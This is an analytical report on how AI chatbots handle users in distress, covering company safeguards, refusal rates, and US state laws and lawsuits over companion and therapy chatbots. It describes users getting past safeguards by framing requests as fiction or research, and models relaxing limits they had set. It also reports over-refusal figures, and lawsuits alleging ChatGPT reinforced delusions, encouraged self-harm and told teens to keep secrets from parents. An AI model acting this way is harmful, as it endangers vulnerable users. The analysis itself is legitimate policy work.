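Google launched Gemini 4 Argon in October. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers training, safeguards that operate while the model replies, monitoring after launch and action against accounts. Its misuse assessment starts with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, then turns to cybersecurity. Safeguards against people seeking weapons are weak evidence of how a model responds to someone in despair. Another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, had the highest failure rate in Mock and colleagues' simulations.

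### Written rules on fiction and roleplay

OpenAI's rules for adults focus more on signs of risk than on whether a request is fictional. In October 2025, OpenAI revised its Model Spec to say more explicitly that models should avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may relate to distress, respond safely to possible delusion or mania, and pay closer attention to indirect signs of suicide risk. A reasonable reading is that ChatGPT may write a story about an office conspiracy, but should be wary if the user has already said that the conspiracy is real and that he is its victim.

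OpenAI has also trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse more requests when its systems flag a user as potentially high-risk. This resembles a persistent safety state, but OpenAI describes it as a protection against dual-use risks, not as a response to distress. Dual-use risks come from knowledge that can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes.

Anthropic's classifier flags fictional scenarios centred on suicide or self-harm as well as apparent suicidal thoughts, so the banner offering help can appear even if the user has disclosed nothing personal. In its tests, Anthropic classes fiction, research and indirect expressions of distress as ambiguous, meaning the right answer depends on context. Anthropic also instructs the model on Claude.ai not to describe self-harm as effective, even if the user insists that it is. This rule should be harder to get around by reframing a request, because it applies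 whatever the user's purpose.

Anthropic states in its protocol on suicide and self-harm that Claude is not intended to provide therapy, diagnoses or treatment recommendations. Users can still assign Claude the role of a therapist, and that statement does not specify how Claude should behave in that role.

One of Anthropic's election tests suggests a good way to handle fiction. When a user asked for a deceptive phone call scene for a novel, the model helped with the scene but left out the script for the call, which would have worked just as well in real life. A chatbot could treat a novel about suicide the same way, writing about the character's grief but withholding dangerous information. This only works if the harmful part can be separated from the story, but in Marek's story the plot itself is harmful.

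The models also don't always follow the rules. Anthropic's reviewers found that the model behind Fable 5.1 sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set, and that it seemed somewhat more susceptible than Mythos 5 to framings that made a harmful request look legitimate. In tests on violent extremism, for example, it was slightly more likely to voice an extremist character when the user presented the request as an academic or historical exercise. Opus 5 had shown a similar weakness when requests were framed as fiction or roleplay. Anthropic says these failures were not widespread and that its Claude.ai instructions partly reduce them.

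### What the protections cost users

Refusals of harmless questions now seem rare, at least in the companies' tests. Fable 5.1 refused none of Anthropic's harmless test requests about suicide and self-harm when it had no system instructions, and 0.45% when it had the Claude.ai instructions. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than earlier models to refuse harmless requests or add judgemental caveats. But these figures would not capture a crisis banner that interrupts a grieving writer, or a reply that answers the question in a suddenly clinical tone.

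Someone who has confided in one model for months may feel rejected when a switch to another model changes the tone, and this happens just when they raise something painful. Turley explained the routing system in response to what he called "strong reactions" from users, saying that these conversations need extra care and that the switch is temporary. OpenAI has also tried to make its models set limits warmly. In one of OpenAI's sample answers, ChatGPT tells a user who prefers AI to people that it is there to "add to the good things people give you, not replace them".

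Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, and that model did best at recovering from sycophantic conversations, but testers sometimes found the pushback excessive. Anthropic therefore reduced it in Opus 4.5. It thinks this probably explains why Opus 4.5 scored lower. The change was reasonable for most users, but it may have left less protection for the few who most need someone to disagree with them.

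Commercial incentives complicate the choice. The Decoder reported that a leaked OpenAI strategy paper from January 2025 described "interactions with real people" as competition for ChatGPT. OpenAI says in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it does not aim to hold people's attention or measure success by time spent. It does look at whether they return daily, weekly or monthly as a sign that ChatGPT is useful, but someone who has become emotionally dependent would also return every day.

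The protections also reduce privacy. Safety summaries require OpenAI to keep some record of a person's distress, and Trusted Contact may involve both a reviewer and someone the user knows. Adults choose whether to enrol in Trusted Contact and whom it may alert. Teenagers have less choice, and an alert could be dangerous if the parent who receives it is the reason for the distress. One protection for privacy, as of August 2025, was OpenAI's policy of not reporting self-harm cases to the police. OpenAI later reported that, in ordinary chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without safety summaries. This suggests that the summaries don't make ordinary replies noticeably worse, but the comparison didn't test whether users want OpenAI to keep them.

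Age prediction will treat some adults as minors. If it misclassified 1% of 900 million adults (both numbers are invented), nine million would get the more restricted version. For most, this would be an annoyance, but it could matter more to an adult recovering from an eating disorder, because OpenAI sets stricter limits for minors on that subject. A looser threshold would restrict fewer adults but classify more teenagers as adults. OpenAI accepts such restrictions because some risks are more common or more severe for people under 18.

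Anthropic requires users of Claude.ai to be adults, citing the greater risk to younger people. Its classifiers flag users who say they are under 18, and it disables accounts that it confirms belong to minors. This policy means Anthropic doesn't have to design a chatbot for teenagers, but a 17-year-old who mentions their age while asking for help could lose their account.

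## State laws and state lawsuits on chatbots that people confide in

OpenAI and Anthropic added most of their protections voluntarily and could withdraw them, but state law can require some of them. California, New York and Illinois have laws in force on chatbots that act as companions or therapists, and at least ten states have sued OpenAI.

Policymakers worry most about companion apps such as Character.AI, but IAPP's *A view from DC* points out that people often use general-purpose chatbots in the same way. The laws of California, New York and Illinois do not mention users who reframe a request or assign the chatbot a persona. Whether these laws protect someone who confides in ChatGPT depends on how courts interpret a few phrases in them.

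### California's companion-chatbot law

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like answers, is "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and can sustain a relationship across several conversations. The law exempts bots used "only" for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical assistance. It probably covers ChatGPT, because ChatGPT remembers earlier conversations and people use it for far more than work. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, also thinks the definition may cover multipurpose tools.

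A company must maintain a protocol "for preventing the production of suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content" and publish its details. As part of the protocol, the company must refer users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

The law makes no exception for fiction or research, so a user's claim that a request is for either does not make a harmful reply acceptable. But the law only requires the company to maintain a protocol for preventing such replies, not to ensure that it always works. If a user got past ChatGPT's safeguards with such a claim, OpenAI could respond that it had a protocol and had published it. A court would then have to decide how often a protocol can fail and still meet the requirement. The referral rule is easier to get around, because a user who attributes suicidal thoughts to a fictional character has arguably not expressed any.

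Companies must disclose that a chatbot is artificial only if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. Sophie Rottenberg created her therapist persona, Harry, herself, so this rule probably would not have applied to her. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them to take a break at least every three hours. According to OpenAI, few teenagers use ChatGPT for that long without stopping. A teenager who gives a false age may not get the reminder at all.

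From July 2027, companies must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. That number will be hard to interpret. In Adam Raine's case, it would have included the referrals that OpenAI says ChatGPT gave him, but not the dangerous information that his parents say ChatGPT also gave him.

### New York's companion law

New York's definition is narrower. New York State Senate's *Section 1700* (2025) covers systems "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship", but only if they do so by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted emotional questions and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. The law exempts tools "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance.

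ChatGPT has a memory and will discuss personal matters for as long as the user likes. Its emotional questions may not count as unprompted, since most follow from something the user has typed. OpenAI could also argue that it designed ChatGPT as an assistant, and that the user created the relationship by turning it into a confidant. A persona like Harry could therefore make the law less likely to apply. However, several states now allege that OpenAI deliberately made ChatGPT imitate compassion, which would weaken this argument if proved.

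If New York's law applies, the company must have a protocol with "reasonable efforts for detecting and addressing" suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and the protocol must include a referral to crisis services (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*). The company must also notify users that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of a conversation and every three hours (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702*, 2025).

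A chatbot might give a helpline number when a user discloses a wish to hurt themselves, then supply dangerous information once the user claims an academic purpose. The chatbot would have made the required referral. The state could still argue that it had not made reasonable efforts at "addressing" the risk, but the law does not define that word.

### Illinois's limits on AI therapy

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* bars anyone from offering therapy to the public, "including through the use of Internet-based artificial intelligence", unless a licensed professional conducts it. The act defines therapy as services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental or behavioural health. It exempts religious counselling, peer support and public self-help materials that are not presented as therapy.

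Taken literally, "improve" could cover much of what ChatGPT does for a lonely user. But the ban applies to whoever provides, advertises or offers the service, so if the user writes the therapist persona, OpenAI can say it offered only a general assistant.

Character.AI faces more legal risk because people can find therapist characters on its platform. In *No license required*, Hengesbach and Winters (2026) tested five of the most popular ones. All five claimed their conversations were confidential, although the company's terms allow it to share user data. Two at first discouraged a test user from abruptly stopping antidepressants but later supported the user in coming off them.

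The act does not require any safeguards against self-harm, let alone ones that withstand reframing. It may even prevent a useful safeguard, because it bars licensed professionals from letting AI "detect emotions or mental states". Read literally, that would stop a therapist from using a classifier to flag suicide risk in patients' messages. The rule does not apply to OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Laws that take effect in 2027

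Tennessee's law on mental health and AI, which took effect on 1 July 2026, is the only one of the 2026 AI safety laws listed by WashU Law that is in force. Oregon's and Washington's laws take effect on 1 January 2027, and Idaho's and Nebraska's in July 2027. There appears to be no comparable federal law.

Washington's law comes closest to requiring safeguards that withstand reframing. Companies must take reasonable measures to prevent content "encouraging or describing how to commit self-harm". This rule covers what the chatbot writes, so it still applies when a user gives a false purpose. Companies must also try to stop a chatbot from claiming to be human, even when a user asks directly, which limits what a therapist persona can claim. The law's definition of a companion resembles California's, so it probably includes general-purpose chatbots. The law also targets chatbots that encourage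 minors to keep things from their parents, as Adam Raine's parents allege ChatGPT did.

Oregon requires "additional intervention" if a user continues to express suicidal thoughts after a referral. This is a step towards the persistent safety state that Schoene and Canca proposed, though Gluck notes that the law does not define "additional intervention". The requirement also might not apply to a user who switches to talking about a fictional character, since that user may no longer be expressing suicidal thoughts. Oregon's definition of a companion is close to New York's, so the law may not cover ChatGPT. Its protections for minors reach further than California's, because they apply when a company has "reason to believe" that a user is under 18. A prediction from OpenAI's age-prediction system that a user is under 18 would probably meet that standard.

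These laws would help Marek, the insurance clerk, very little, because he has not mentioned self-harm and the laws do not require a chatbot to question an adult's false beliefs.

### Who can enforce the laws

The laws differ in who can act against a company and what it might have to pay.

| State | In force from | Who can act | Money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | 1 August 2025 | State licensing department | Up to $10,000 per violation |
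| New York | 5 November 2025 | Attorney general | Up to $15,000 per day |
| California | 1 January 2026 | People the violation injured | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| Oregon | 1 January 2027 | People the violation injured | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| Washington | 1 January 2027 | Individuals, through the state's consumer protection act | No fixed amount in the chatbot law |

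New York State Senate's *Section 1703* (2025) lets the attorney general go to court when a company is about to break the law, before anyone is hurt. But the law gives individuals no right to sue, according to National Law Review's *New York Enacts Legislation Regulating Algorithmic Pricing and AI Companions*, so a family cannot use it if the attorney general does nothing. Californians can sue under their state's law, but only after an injury they can trace to a violation. The $1,000 minimum in damages is trivial for OpenAI. Having to hand over transcripts and internal records may put more pressure on the company.

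### Florida's suit

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI and Sam Altman. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses the company of promising that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" when it was dangerous for them.

Florida's allegations about safeguards that minors can get around focus on age checks. The state alleges that the free version of ChatGPT has none, that the paid version asks for an age but does not verify it, and that children under 13 can register with a false date of birth. The state also alleges that parental controls work only if a family chooses to link accounts, and that parents cannot ask to see what a child has told ChatGPT.

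OpenAI responded to similar concerns later in June, when several states were investigating it. According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026), the company said it had built age prediction, released tools for parents and banned advertising aimed at children. This only partly answers the concerns, because age prediction estimates a user's age without verifying it. But it weakens the claim that free users face no age check of any kind.

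Some of Florida's evidence is weaker than its complaint suggests. The complaint cites Andrew Clark's test of therapy bots to claim that chatbots "including ChatGPT" supported a teenager's month-long isolation 90% of the time. That figure is for all ten bots in the test, and ChatGPT endorsed only one of the test's six proposals.

Florida's consumer-protection claims largely avoid the misuse defence that OpenAI raised against Adam Raine's parents. They concern what OpenAI sold and promised, so a safeguard that children can easily get round is evidence against the company. The state also claims negligence and product defects, and on those claims it faces many of the same difficulties as the Raines.

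Florida wants the court to end these practices, require verifiable parental consent before OpenAI collects data from children under 13, and stop the company from misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks. It also seeks damages and up to $10,000 for each wilful violation.

### The suits of October 2026

On 14 October, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. They used consumer-protection laws because Idaho and Nebraska's chatbot laws are not yet in force. Bernard and Hendrix found long identical passages in the complaints, and the states share the same lawyers, so the suits are not eight independent sets of findings.

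The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to seem agreeable and compassionate so that people would trust it, and that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions and sometimes encouraged users to harm themselves. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and at times discourages them from telling parents, friends or the authorities, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Bernard and Hendrix report that the complaints also describe some safeguards as easy to get around.

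According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states want penalties, damages, and court orders that would change how ChatGPT operates and strengthen its protections. Some also want limits on self-improving AI, which have little to do with people who confide in chatbots.

In a statement quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI replied that "no system can be perfect" and that many other AI products lack its protections for young people. It also asked for industry-wide policies. The statement does not address the allegation that OpenAI overstated ChatGPT's safety, since a company can have better protections than its rivals and still exaggerate them.

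Timing may help OpenAI more. Fortune notes that all the allegations may predate August, when the company launched ChatGPT for Teens. Later improvements would not excuse earlier violations, but they could make a judge less willing to order further changes. The states respond that the current version may be no less dangerous, and the advocacy group Common Sense Media says some of its protections do not work as intended.

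Oregon had also sued OpenAI by 17 November (Campbell, 2026, *Oregon is the latest state to sue OpenAI over child safety*). Such suits can change products without a final judgment. In August, Meta settled similar claims from nearly every state for $18 billion and agreed to stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram.

### Free speech

Rules about what a chatbot may write could conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Gluck raises this concern about Oregon's limits on how chatbots behave with minors, such as a ban on simulating emotional dependence. The federal government may raise it too. A December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws on free-speech and interstate-commerce grounds, according to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*.

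A requirement to show a helpline number restricts very little speech. Washington's rule on self-harm content restricts more, because it applies whatever the user's purpose, even if the user is writing a novel. This breadth makes the rule harder to evade by reframing a request, but also easier to challenge in court. Its defenders can reply that it requires only reasonable measures, and that a chatbot can still write about a character's despair without describing a method. If a court struck the rule down, the rest of Washington's law could survive because it has a severability clause, which Oregon's law lacks.

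### Lost access to support

Strict laws could also take support away from people who have no alternative. Hengesbach and Winters cite an estimate of 1,600 Americans with anxiety or depression for every available provider. They also acknowledge research in which people reported benefits from chatbots, including healing from trauma and loss. But they argue that using chatbots to make up for the shortage of providers may do more harm than good.

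In a health advisory, the American Psychological Association similarly tells people not to rely on chatbots or wellness apps "to deliver psychotherapy or psychological treatment". This is sound advice for anyone choosing between a chatbot and a therapist, but it is less useful to someone on a waiting list. The advisory is also not binding on companies.

The objection is strongest against Illinois's ban. The ban applies to companies that offer therapy, so a purpose-built chatbot like Ash is at greater legal risk than ChatGPT. If such services left the state, some of their users would probably turn to general-purpose chatbots. Supporters can reply that untested products should not be presented as treatment, and that the act does not restrict self-help materials or peer support. Licensing chatbots that pass independent tests would meet both concerns better than a ban, but the act does not provide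 for it.

### Compliance by disclaimer

Companies may be able to satisfy much of the law with notices. Maintaining a self-harm protocol demands more than reminding users that the chatbot is not human, but a company might argue that a published policy and a helpline number are enough to meet this duty under California's and New York's laws. Lawmakers could address this by requiring companies to test whether their protocols still work when users reframe requests, give the chatbot a persona or hold long conversations, and to publish the failure rates.

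Federal regulation of medical products has a similar weakness. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether software is a medical device mainly by its intended use, which it judges largely from the maker's claims. Its policy has been not to enforce device rules against low-risk wellness products that do not claim to diagnose or treat a condition. Slingshot presents Ash as a wellbeing app, and Anthropic states that Claude is not intended to provide therapy. The FDA could still argue that a chatbot is not low-risk if people tell it about suicidal thoughts. Unless it does, a company can avoid the device rules by describing its product carefully, even if many customers use it as a therapist.
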